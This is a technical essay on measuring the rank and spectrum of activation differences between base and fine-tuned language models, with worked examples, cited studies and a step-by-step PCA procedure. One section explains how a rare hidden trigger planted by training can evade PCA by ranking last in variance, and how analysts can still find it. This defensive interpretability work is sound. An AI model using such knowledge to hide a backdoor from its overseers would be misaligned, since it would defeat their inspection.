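This can make the spectrum of the activation differences even steeper than that of the inputs. If the gs are independent random vectors, one step of plain gradient descent on inputs with mean zero makes ΔWᵀΔW roughly proportional to Σ, whereas a random update makes it proportional to the identity. Substituting this into the expression above gives eigenvalues proportional to the squares of those of Σ. If the inputs have 60% of their variance in one direction and the other 40% spread equally over 1,000 more, the differences have 99.96% of their variance in one direction. Real gs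 are not random, and Adam's rescaling would change the result, so this calculation shows only the sign of the effect, not its size.

*ZO-Act* (2026) provides some direct evidence from full fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the query matrices at three depths, the strongest input direction hardly changed during training, and it alone captured a clear portion of the gradient's energy. The random-update result is therefore a baseline for a real fine-tune. To estimate how much of a steep spectrum is inherited, an analyst can add a random update of the same size to the base model and repeat the PCA.

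### Sixty-four available directions, one in use

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a very concentrated case. They studied tasks in which a model must infer something its training examples only imply, such as which city a codename stands for, given the city's distances from other cities. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, then recorded the vector the adapter added at 40 tokens. Half the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

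The adapter could have used 64 directions, but the vectors it added lay along almost the same line, with nearly all pairs having a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. Some may have pointed in opposite directions along that line. Wang and colleagues also replaced the adapter with a constant vector along the line. The constant vector matched the adapter in early layers on a task about identifying a hidden function, but its results varied more and generalised less well.

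The formula δ = ΔWx applies exactly here, because the measured vectors are the adapter's own output. Under this formula, the adapter may itself have been close to rank one, or it may have had many directions while the inputs strongly activated only one of them. The adapter's singular values would show which is true, but the paper doesn't report them. The sample is also small, at forty tokens, and it excludes the earliest positions, where the added vectors sometimes became much larger.

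### A rank-one change can spread

Activation differences that lie along one direction can spread into many only through a nonlinear step. If the weight change adds the same vector to every activation and the next layer is linear, that layer's output also shifts by a constant vector, so the differences still lie along one direction.

A small example shows what a nonlinear layer can do. Let e₁ to e₅ be unit vectors along five coordinates, and let the inputs be e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ in equal numbers. The weight change

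ΔW = e₅(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)ᵀ

has rank one and adds e₅ to every input. The next layer, which fine-tuning has not touched, has four neurons. Neuron j computes

ReLU((eⱼ + e₅)·h − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds the result times eⱼ to the residual stream. The table follows an input eⱼ through both models.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
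| Activation before the neurons | eⱼ | eⱼ + e₅ | e₅ |
| Neuron j | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 | 1 |
| The other three neurons | ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | 0 |
| Activation after the neurons | eⱼ | 2eⱼ + e₅ | e₅ + eⱼ |

Before the layer, all the difference energy lies along e₅. After it, the four differences are e₅ + e₁, e₅ + e₂, e₅ + e₃ and e₅ + e₄, each with a squared length of 2. Their average is e₅ + ¼(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄), which has a squared length of 1.25, or 62.5% of 2. The remaining 0.75 divides equally among three directions perpendicular to the average. The uncentred energy shares are 62.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 12.5%, and centring would leave only the last three.

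The added e₅ raises every neuron to its threshold, and the input then determines which neuron fires. The extra directions were already present in the base model's inputs and neurons, and the rank-one change only allowed the neurons to fire.

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons of the same kind, the top direction has about 50% of the energy and each of the other 999 has 0.05%. The stable rank is about 2, but the 90% energy rank is 800. Later layers can also make the original direction less prominent. For example, if each of the four neurons wrote 3eⱼ instead of eⱼ, the top direction's share would fall to 32.5%.

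### Attention spreads the change too

Attention is nonlinear in a different way. Each token position compares its query with the keys of the positions it can attend to, then averages their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, work through what happens when low-rank adapters change the query and key matrices. The direct output of a rank-r adapter stays within r dimensions. But the match between a query and a key is a product of the two, so changing both adds three terms: the old query with the change in the key, the change in the query with the old key, and the two changes together. All three depend on the surrounding text, so even a rank-one change to the queries can shift attention towards whatever tokens are in the context and move the output in the direction of those tokens' values.

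A change to the value matrix can affect activations in more directions than its rank, even if the attention weights stay the same. A rank-4 adapter on this matrix turns each token into four numbers. Each attention head averages those numbers over the earlier tokens using its own attention weights, then writes the result through its own part of the output matrix. In a model with 16 heads, the adapter can therefore produce up to 64 directions in a single layer.

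### Differences accumulate through the layers

In a full transformer, only the first changed layer receives the same input in both models. Let f be what a layer adds to the residual stream before fine-tuning and f′ what it adds afterwards. Let h be the base activations entering the layer, including those at earlier positions, and δ the differences already present in them. The differences after the layer are

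δ + [f(h + δ) − f(h)] + [f′(h + δ) − f(h + δ)]

The first term is the difference already present in the layer's input, which the residual stream carries forward. The second is how the layer's output would change with its original weights when its input changes, as with the four neurons. Only the last term comes from the layer's own weight change, and it also depends on the changed input. PCA on the residual stream is run on the sum of all three terms, so it mixes their effects.

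Adding up many small changes can raise the rank even if the network is entirely linear. For two linear layers, the total change is

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂(W₁ + ΔW₁)

If each ΔW has rank R, each term on the right has rank at most R, and their sum can have rank 2R. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) extend this to L layers, where the limit is RL. They also prove that suitable adapters can exactly reproduce any total change of rank RL if certain matrices built from the original weights are invertible. In a linear network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, adapters of rank 128 could therefore turn the model into any other linear map, although training might not find such adapters.

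Layers can also undo each other's changes. If W₁ and W₂ are both the identity, and fine-tuning turns them into an invertible matrix M and its inverse, both weight changes can have full rank while the final output doesn't change.

Later layers may also narrow the differences, because a layer's additions aren't spread equally across all directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other (2026)* reports that the vectors a single Llama layer added at 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text were concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. If the layer's response to a change stays in the same dimensions, a diffuse change early in the model could become more concentrated in later layers, and that concentration would come from the base model's weights.

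### Why δ = BAx fails for a whole LoRA model

A LoRA update is a product BA, and the activation difference it causes is sometimes simplified to BAx. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, defines the difference between the adapted and base residual streams this way, leaving out a constant. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to write activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For the study, Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma-2-9B.

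That equation is correct only for one adapter's own output on an unchanged input. Prasanth K put adapters on all four attention matrices, and the reported number of trained parameters matches adapters in all 42 layers. The measurements come from the residual stream after each of six layers, the earliest being layer 5. By then, several layers of adapters have changed the activations, and the unchanged parts of the model have processed those altered activations.

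The mistake affects the paper's claim that the difference may have an effective rank well above r, depending on the inputs. This is impossible for BAx, because every output is a combination of the r columns of B, but it is quite possible for the differences that Prasanth K measured.

The paper's direct evidence for a high rank is that the differences varied along every coordinate of the residual stream. This doesn't establish a high rank, because differences along the single direction (1, 1, …, 1) also vary along every coordinate but have rank one. The paper reports no singular values that would determine the rank.

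Its other results offer some indirect support. If the differences from the rank-4 adapters lay in a four-dimensional space, a dictionary of 16,384 directions should have reconstructed them almost perfectly. On new text, the reconstruction error was about 34% of the length of the difference at layer 5 and 61% at layer 38. This is weak evidence because training also penalised the autoencoders for using many or large components, which could explain part of the error.

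The size of the differences fits accumulation better. For the rank-4 adapters, the average length of the difference grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. Activations often get longer with depth anyway, but a measure of similarity between the base and adapted activations also fell, from 0.999 to 0.938. The adapter's rank had little effect, since the average length at layer 38 was 331 for rank 32. Yet on test prompts these models gave the same outputs as the base model, so large activation differences don't always change what a model writes.

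## Running the analysis on activations, step by step

The rank of ΔW does not determine the rank of the activation differences, so researchers have to measure the differences on real text. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Check that the fine-tuned model descends from the base model, using the cosine of their weights.
2. Convert each text to tokens once and save the result.
3. Run both models on the saved tokens.
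4. Record both models' activations at the same layer and token positions, in 32-bit precision.
5. Subtract, and stack the activation differences as the rows of D.
6. Calculate the mean shift, subtract it from every row, and take the SVD of the centred table.
7. Repeat the calculation on resampled prompts, and test the main directions on new prompts.
8. Repeat it on comparison data that lack the effect of the training under study.

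*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* has public code, the diffing-toolkit, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* has public scripts for an analysis much like this one.

Two quick checks catch many programming errors. Comparing the base model with itself should give differences of zero or nearly zero. Adding one fixed vector to every base activation, and treating the results as the fine-tuned model's activations, should give a mean shift equal to that vector and no variance around it.

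### Give both models the same tokens

If each model writes its own reply to a prompt, token 30 may be "because" in one reply and a comma in the other, so subtracting the activations mostly measures the difference between two words. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports a lowest cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two models' activations on identical text. For vectors of equal length, this means the squared length of the difference is 8% of the activation's squared length. If different words gave activations with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the squared length of their difference would equal the activation's, which is at least 12 times as large as the effect of the training.

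Different input text can also produce activation differences that look low-rank. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared one model's activations on contrasting prompts for six properties, including risk and effort, without changing any weights. The six average differences lay almost along one line, which the paper attributes to a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. An analyst who gave two models slightly different prompts could easily mistake such a signal for an effect of fine-tuning.

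The analysis can still include replies, as long as both models process the same ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that chat models can adopt, ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on replies written by the instruction-tuned version. The main components of variation between characters were nearly identical in the two models. Some of that similarity may come from the shared text, but shared text alone can't create a difference between the models. Which model wrote the replies still matters, because a reply that is typical of one model may be very unlikely under the other. Running both models on each model's replies, and reporting the results for each set separately, shows how much this matters.

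Chat models take input in a fixed format, the *chat template*, in which special tokens mark each speaker's turn. Software may apply a different template to each model, and some templates add a default system message or the current date. The safest method is to apply one template, save the tokens for use with both models, and check that each token number stands for the same piece of text in both. If the base model was not trained on the special tokens, that will account for part of the difference at those positions. A second run on plain text shows whether the result depends on these tokens.

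Even one extra token can change the result. Delisle and Tan ran Gemma-2-2B with and without the token that its software normally adds at the start of a text. The first principal component of the activations accounted for 77% of the variance with the token and 9% without it. If only one of the two models being compared received this token, the activations it causes would be included in the difference between them.

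In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) give a good example of matching inputs. They placed the same system message before each of 6,000 coding requests, left out the replies, and ran the base and fine-tuned models on identical tokens.

### Choose the recording site and the precision

"Layer 12" is ambiguous because some programs number the layers from zero and others count the word embeddings as layer zero. Software may also return the last layer's output after a final normalisation step, which can change whether the activations look low-rank. Delisle and Tan found that, in Pythia-160M, the first principal component of the last layer's activations accounted for 64% of the variance before that step and 6% after it, on the same prompts.

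Models usually run in bf16, but for this analysis it is better to load the weights and do all the computation in 32-bit precision. Converting the activations to 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the digits lost in bf16.

For most tokens, the loss of precision is small. Rounding a pair of activations to bf16 adds an error of about 0.2% of their length, and the rounding inside each layer adds more. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* ran everything in bf16, but its cosine similarities imply differences of roughly 4% to 28% of the activations' length, well above the error from a single rounding.

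Very large values are the exception. Near 10,000, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 64 apart, so rounding can move a value by up to 32. If a typical activation difference has a length of 10, a single error of 32 has about ten times its squared length. Large values also tend to occur in the same few coordinates across texts, so rounding alone could produce a table of differences with one dominant direction.

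### Separate the mean shift from the rest

Let μ be the mean shift. Each of the N rows of D is μ plus a deviation from it, δᵢ = μ + (δᵢ − μ). Squaring the lengths and averaging over the rows gives

(1/N) Σ ‖δᵢ‖² = ‖μ‖² + (1/N) Σ ‖δᵢ − μ‖²

The cross term disappears because the deviations add up to zero, so the mean squared difference equals the squared length of the mean shift plus the total variance. SVD of the uncentred table divides up the whole mean squared difference, while PCA divides up only the variance.

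Suppose the mean shift has a squared length of 9, and the deviations have a total variance of 1, spread evenly over 50 directions perpendicular to the mean shift.

| | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Average energy per row | 10 | 1 |
| Top direction's share | 90% | 2% |
| Stable rank | 1.1 | 50 |
| 90% energy rank | 1 | 45 |

Both columns are correct. Fine-tuning has shifted every activation by a large amount in the same direction, and it has also made a smaller change that depends on the text and has no leading direction. Both results are needed to describe the overall change, because it looks rank one without centring, and centring removes the shared shift, which makes up 90% of it.

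Centring can also raise the top share. If the mean shift has squared length 5 and the deviations have variance 5 along a single perpendicular direction, the top share is 50% before centring and 100% after it. The uncentred directions generally mix the mean shift with the variation around it. One of them lies exactly along the mean shift only if the mean shift is also a principal direction of the centred data, so a strong first direction in an uncentred SVD should be labelled "the mean shift" only after checking the cosine between the two.

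The same relation holds for whole matrices:

average of δδᵀ = Σ + μμᵀ

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the differences. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this identity to bound how far centring can change a measure of similarity between two tasks. The bound depends on the squared mean divided by the Frobenius norm of the covariance, and the paper recommends reporting that ratio so that readers can check whether ignoring the mean was safe. For a single fine-tune, a simpler figure is the share of the mean squared difference that comes from the mean shift, which is 90% in the example.

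The identity also saves memory. A table with a million rows and 4,096 columns takes about 16 GB in 32-bit precision, but a program can keep running totals of δ and δδᵀ and calculate the mean and covariance from them at the end. These totals should use 64-bit numbers, because subtracting a large μμᵀ from a nearly equal matrix loses digits. Stable rank and entropy effective rank must then be calculated from the square roots of the covariance's eigenvalues. If the software computes only the first few components, the energy shares must still use the total variance as their denominator, or they will be too high.

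Papers differ in when they centre the data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) measures the rank of a single table without centring, but centres its tables before comparing the directions they use, and compares the mean directions separately. This is reasonable, but its rank figures are not comparable with those of a paper that centres first. I would report the mean shift and the centred spectrum separately in every case.

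Subtracting one overall average does not remove every constant shift. If fine-tuning moves coding prompts by one fixed vector and chat prompts by another, the centred table has a component that separates the two groups, even though the shift is constant within each group.

Each row can be the difference at a single token or the average difference over a prompt. Cao and colleagues averaged over the tokens of each prompt so that long prompts would not count more than short ones. Averaging also changes the spectrum, because it shrinks the variation between tokens but leaves the mean shift unchanged. If the deviations in the example were independent between tokens, averaging 20 tokens per prompt would cut the variance from 1 to 0.05 and raise the uncentred top share from 90% to 99%. Sampling the same number of tokens from every prompt also keeps long prompts from dominating, but does not shrink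 the variation between tokens.

### How many prompts are enough

A centred table with N rows has at most N − 1 components, because the rows add up to zero, so any N − 1 of them determine the last. With 100 prompts and one row per prompt, the 90% energy rank can't exceed 90, even if the model has thousands of dimensions and the differences are pure noise.

Small samples also exaggerate the strongest direction's share of the variance. In the example, each of the 50 directions actually holds 2%. The random-matrix formula for stable rank gives the top direction about 5.8% in a sample of 100 independent rows and about 2.3% in a sample of 10,000.

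Taking more tokens from the same prompts helps less than adding prompts, because tokens in one text share a topic, a format and much of their context. A standard formula from survey statistics shows the effect on an estimated average. If each prompt contributes T tokens and the correlation between tokens of the same prompt is ρ, then N tokens are worth about

N / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 prompts, 20 tokens from each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 rows are worth about 190. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used at most 2,000 token positions per task, from 100 test examples in three tasks and only 13 in the fourth, tool calling. Its tool-calling spectrum may therefore say more about those 13 texts than about tool calling.

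To measure the uncertainty, an analyst can draw as many prompts as the sample contains, with replacement, keep all the rows of each, and recalculate the mean shift and the spectrum. Repeating this several hundred times shows how much each figure varies. Resampling individual tokens instead of whole prompts would treat neighbouring tokens as independent and understate the uncertainty. Delisle and Tan resampled whole articles when they checked one of their results on GPT-2. Repeated prompts make a resampled spectrum slightly steeper than the original, so the spread of the results is more informative than their average.

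Individual components may be unstable even when the spectrum is stable. In the 50-direction example, all the true variances are equal, so each resample would produce a different first component. It is worth checking that a component reappears across resamples before interpreting it. If several components have similar singular values, the comparison should be between the subspaces they span.

### Test the components on new prompts

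PCA picks directions that fit its own sample, so the energy shares from that sample are too optimistic. A fairer test calculates μ and the top k directions from one set of prompts and applies them to another. With P as the projection onto those k directions, the share of the new variation that they capture is

Σ ‖P(δᵢ − μ)‖² / Σ ‖δᵢ − μ‖²

with both sums over the new prompts. The correction can be large. For 100 rows of pure noise in 1,152 dimensions, the top 10 components hold about 15% of the variance in their own sample, but capture less than 1% in a new one.

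The reconstruction test in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* was harder because the new prompts came from different datasets. The researchers fine-tuned models on risky financial advice or insecure code and tested the components on harmful requests or ordinary user questions. At the last token of the prompt, the average cosine between the reconstructed and real differences rose steadily as components were added, reaching about 0.7 to 0.9 with 128 components.

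For a plain projection, cosines of 0.7 and 0.9 mean that the reconstruction holds 49% and 81% of the energy. But the researchers added the mean shift back before calculating the cosine, so a reconstruction could score well with no components. In the example where the mean shift holds 90% of the energy, it alone has a cosine of about 0.95 with a typical difference. The steady rise shows that the components did contribute and suggests that a handful was not enough. All these models used LoRA, so the test doesn't show how well components transfer after full fine-tuning.

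The result also depended on how similar the new prompts were to the training prompts. The researchers measured how much of each new prompt's activation, before fine-tuning, lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. At layer 32, with 128 directions, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality at the last token, compared with 3% for random directions. At layer 64 it explained only 26%. Anyone reporting such a result should therefore state whether the new prompts came from the same source as the training prompts.

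### Compare with data that lack the effect

Whether a top share of 60% is unusual depends on what the same procedure finds without the training of interest. Four baselines and a check on numerical error each rule out a different explanation for a high share.

| Comparison | How to make it | What a clear gap rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled columns | Shuffle each column of the centred table separately | Chance patterns in a small sample, or a few coordinates with high variance |
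| Base activations | Run the same PCA on the base model's activations | The differences are only as concentrated as ordinary activations |
| Random weight change | Add random numbers of the same size as ΔW to the base weights | Any change of this size would have the same effect |
| Unrelated fine-tune | Train the same base model on other data with the same settings | Any training would have the same effect |
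| Numerical floor | Run the base model twice with a different batch size or precision | Rounding error |

Shuffling the columns, as in parallel analysis, keeps the variance of each coordinate but removes the correlations between them. If one coordinate holds 90% of the variance, the top component's share will be about 90% both before and after shuffling, so there will be no gap even though the variance is concentrated. Shuffling single tokens also breaks the links between tokens of the same prompt, which makes the test too easy to pass. Using one row per prompt avoids this.

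Calculating the base model's own spectrum takes very little extra computation, since the activations have already been collected. The spectrum can vary widely between layers of the same model. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 5% of the variance in the word embeddings, 93% after layer 4 and 45% after layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it held about 4% to 5% throughout. If the first component of the activation differences held 60% of their variance, the differences would be less concentrated than the base model's activations after layer 4, but more concentrated than its activations after layer 10.

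*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applies PCA to activation differences after full fine-tuning of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The top component of the centred differences held 68% to 89% of the variance at layer 7 and 17% to 33% at layer 22. The paper concludes that the change is low-rank in early layers and more distributed in later ones, but it does not compare these figures with the base model's spectrum at the same layers or with any of the other baselines. The PCA included all token positions, and in the older Gemma-2-2B a start marker alone can dominate the spectrum. The pattern may therefore come from Gemma's activations rather than from fine-tuning. Running the same PCA on the base model's activations would be an easy first check.

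Adding a random change to the weights tests more directly whether the spectrum of the activation differences comes from the inputs. For each matrix, the analyst draws independent random numbers, scales them to the Frobenius norm of the real ΔW, adds them to the base weights and repeats the measurement with several random seeds. If the real update came from LoRA, the random one should have the same rank. Random changes can damage a model far more than training does, as they did to arithmetic in Altaf's experiment, and a badly damaged model may have much larger activation differences than the fine-tuned one. In a second version, the analyst shrinks the random change until the mean squared activation difference matches the fine-tuned model's, which separates the effect of size from the effect of direction.

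Comparing against an unrelated fine-tune takes the most compute, but it is the only comparison that can link a spectrum to what the model learned from the training data. It is needed because Altaf found that instruction data and Wikipedia articles produced equally concentrated weight updates on one model. Even if the activation spectra also match, the directions may differ. A direction that appears after both kinds of training is unlikely to be specific to either. Using published fine-tunes of the same base model instead takes less compute, but they usually differ in the amount of training as well as in the data.

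The mean shift also needs comparisons, since a random weight change or an unrelated fine-tune will usually produce one too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* converted the average difference into a list of related words to see whether it revealed the training topic. It then did the same with each model's average activation, to check that the words came from the difference and not from either model's activations alone.

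Running the same program twice with different batch sizes gives a more realistic estimate of the numerical floor than running it twice with identical settings. Changing the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, while identical runs may differ by exactly zero, which would understate the error. Comparing a bf16 run with a 32-bit run shows how much error bf16 would have added. The table of floor differences should have the same rows as the real table, because singular values grow with the number of rows. Directions in the real table with singular values no larger than the floor's largest one cannot be distinguished from rounding error.

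### What a report should state

- The two checkpoints, and the evidence that one descends from the other.
- The source of the texts, the number of prompts and rows, the chat template, and who wrote any replies.
- The layer and the exact point within it, the token positions, and the numerical precision.
- Whether each row is a single token or an average over a prompt.
- The squared length of the mean shift, and its share of the mean squared difference.
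- The centred spectrum, with at least two measures of rank and their variation when whole prompts are resampled.
- The share of variance that the main components capture on new prompts, and where those prompts came from.
- The same figures for each comparison, including the numerical floor.

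## How prompts, token positions and layers alter the result

PCA ranks directions by their energy in the sampled rows, so the result depends on the sample as well as the training. For the same two models, PCA can find one dominant direction or dozens with similar energy, depending on the prompts, token positions and layer.

### The prompt mix sets the energy shares

Suppose fine-tuning shifted activations in a different direction for each of three kinds of prompt: maths prompts, code prompts and prompts that the model should refuse. The three directions are perpendicular, and the shifts have the same length. Each direction's energy is then proportional to the number of rows from its kind of prompt.

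| | 90% maths, 5% code, 5% refusals | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncentred energy shares | 90%, 5%, 5% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Uncentred stable rank | 1.1 | 3 |
| Centred energy shares | 73%, 27% | 50%, 50% |

Training had the same effect in both columns, but the change looks almost rank one in the first sample and shows three equal directions in the second.

Centring doesn't solve the problem, because the components then separate kinds of prompt and aren't directions along which training moved the activations. The rows take only three different values, and three points always lie in a plane, so centred PCA finds two components. With the 90/5/5 mix, the first separates maths from the other two kinds of prompt, and the second separates code from refusals.

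If each row is one token, the result depends on the mix of tokens rather than the mix of prompts. Equal numbers of each type of prompt would still give a 90/5/5 split of rows if each maths prompt had 18 times as many tokens as each of the others.

A test set from a single benchmark would include only one of the three shifts. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains Llama and Qwen models on mathematics, plots the average activation shift separately for each benchmark. Running PCA separately on each kind of prompt does the same for spectra, and the overlap between the main directions can then be measured. A pooled sample that matches real use is better for estimating how much the model's activations change in practice, and a balanced one for finding out what the training changed.

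### A rare change can be large and still rank last

Suppose the activation differences vary along 100 ordinary directions, each with a variance of 0.01, for a total of 1. Training has also taught the model to react to a rare trigger, such as a secret phrase, which shifts the activation along a separate direction by a vector of squared length 4. If the trigger affects one token in 1,000, its direction has a variance of about 4/1,000 = 0.004 and ranks 101st. An analyst who kept only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance would discard it, even though the squared length of the shift at the trigger token is four times the total variance of the ordinary directions.

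The sample may also miss the trigger. If trigger tokens are scattered at random, a sample of 2,000 tokens contains two of them on average, and about 14% of such samples contain none.

An analyst who suspects a particular trigger can add it to the prompts. The trigger's direction explains more variance than any ordinary direction once the trigger affects more than one token in 400, and it explains about 26% of the total variance at one token in ten. An analyst who has no particular trigger in mind can look at individual rows. In this example, removing the 100 main directions leaves nothing of an ordinary row, while a trigger row still has a squared length of 4. The separation would be less clean in real data, but rows with unusually large remainders are worth reading.

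In *Fresh in memory* (2025), PCA missed an effect of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one dataset and then another. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses one direction in the activations, could tell which dataset a test prompt's content came from, but the two groups overlapped completely along the first two principal components, which held less than 7% and 6% of the variance. This was PCA on activations rather than on differences, and the signal was not rare, so the result supports only the broader point that a useful direction can have low variance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that variance misses much of the information that appears only in certain contexts.

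### Why the first token is different

The choice of token positions matters mostly because the first token of a text often has activations far larger than any other. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found activations of 2,622 in Llama-2-7B, where the median was 0.2. A short text had at most four such values among about 40,000. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

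These massive values hardly depend on the text. The largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive values to zero at one layer, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages made no difference, so the model seems to use them as constants.

The same tokens are usually *attention sinks*, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head's weights at each position must add up to 1, so even when no token contains useful information for the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token.

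Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks add massive activations to the residual stream, the middle layers carry them almost unchanged, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two. An analyst who compares layers 5 and 15 of this model is therefore comparing a layer without massive activations to one with them.

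The relation between massive activations and attention sinks is less settled. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats the sinks as a consequence of massive activations, which make the first token's activation point in nearly the same direction for every text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that in three models massive activations appear before the sinks or with them, but that the causal link depends on the architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text.

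For PCA, it matters more which models and tokens have massive activations. In Llama-2-13B they occur only at the first token, but in Mistral-7B they also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" or "of". Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found them in most of the models they tested, including Gemma 3 1B, but not in OLMo 2 7B. The problem may be smaller in newer designs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model in which an extra gate in the attention layers cut the largest value from 1,053 to 125, although the first token still received about 30% of the attention.

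### One token can dominate the differences

Julian Minder, who worked on *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, reports that the team found the traces through PCA. On text unrelated to the training, one direction dominated the activation differences, mainly because the difference at the first token had a very large norm. In a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on false facts about baking, the team compared the average differences at each of the first 256 positions. Only the average at the first position pointed in a clearly different direction from the others.

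A small relative change at the first token is enough to cause this. In Llama-2-7B, an ordinary activation has 4,096 coordinates, so its length is about 19 if we assume that an ordinary coordinate is about 0.3. If fine-tuning changes ordinary activations by 5% of their length, the squared length of each difference is about 0.9. If it changes the two massive values at the first token by only 1%, the squared length of that difference is about 880. The first token would then account for about 90% of the energy in texts of 100 tokens, but only about half in texts of 1,000 tokens, so text length alone can change the apparent rank.

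Centring hardly helps, because the shift affects only one row in 100, so the overall average contains only a hundredth of it. The first token's share is still about 90% after centring.

If every text begins with the same start marker, this dominant direction has rank one by construction. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first position has the same input in every text and therefore the same activation difference vector. This difference may be a real effect of training, but adding more texts gives no more information about it.

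Averaging the differences over each prompt's tokens doesn't remove the first token's effect. If the first-token difference is the same vector of length 30 in every prompt, it adds a vector of length 0.6 to the average for a 50-token prompt, but only 0.15 for a 200-token prompt. The leading component may then mostly separate short prompts from long ones.

### Dropping, rescaling or separating positions

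| Choice | What it achieves | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the first few tokens | Removes outliers at the start | Real changes at those positions |
| Drop every token with an unusually long activation | Removes outliers wherever they occur | Real changes at those tokens |
| Divide each difference by its length | Gives every token equal weight | How much each token changed |
| Divide each activation by its length, then subtract | Comes closer to what the next weight matrix receives | Changes in length alone |
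| Analyse each position separately | Keeps the first token from swamping the others | The larger sample that comes from pooling positions |

Dropping the start marker is the simplest option. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) drops it at every layer of Gemma 3 27B because of attention sinks and massive activations. But Delisle and Tan found that the dominant component remains in Qwen-2.5-7B even without the marker. A cutoff based on the length of the base activation also catches outliers at later positions.

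Dropping early tokens can also discard the most useful data. The readable traces of narrow fine-tuning came from the first five token positions, and the most informative position varied between models.

The size of a first-token difference is a poor guide to its importance. A large difference may have little influence on the rest of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's activation has a large norm but its keys and values have unusually small norms, so it adds little to the positions that attend to it. However, some models failed in the experiment that set massive values to zero.

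The two kinds of rescaling can give very different results. In the Llama-2-7B example, both massive values changed by 1%, which lengthens the first token's activation but barely changes its direction. Dividing the activations by their lengths before subtracting removes nearly all of this difference. Dividing the difference by its own length keeps the difference's direction and gives it the same weight as any other token's. It also gives full weight to tokens that hardly changed, where the difference may be mostly rounding error.

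Analysing positions separately needs many texts, because each text contributes only one row per position. At a fixed start marker, the difference is the same in every text, so the mean shift is the whole result.

The choice of tokens and the way their activations are processed can reverse a conclusion. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares a measure of how models use their layers with a reference value. For Gemma 3 27B, the measure was above the reference when averaged over all tokens, but below it when only the first token after the start marker was used, when each token's activation vector was scaled to unit length, or when the strongest components were removed. Calculating the spectrum of differences both with and without the first token would take almost no extra work.

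### Early and late layers in Gemma 3 1B

The result also depends on the layer. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, by Ruhaan Chopra, found a much steeper spectrum at layer 7 than at layer 22 of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. The four fine-tuning tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving arithmetic word problems, and refusing harmful requests, with 2,000 training examples each, and calling software tools, with 50.

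The cosine columns compare the activations before and after training. The last column is a rough calculation of what an unchanging first-token difference would produce, as explained below.

| Task | Cosine, layer 7 | Cosine, layer 22 | Leading share, layer 7 | Leading share, layer 22 | Calculated share, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 78.7% | 32.6% | 27% |
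| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.968 | 68.0% | 17.2% | 21% |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.980 | 89.3% | 20.3% | 45% |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 74.8% | 17.7% | 11% |

Chopra may be right that fine-tuning itself works differently at the two depths, because later layers accumulate changes from more preceding layers and can respond to those changes differently on different texts.

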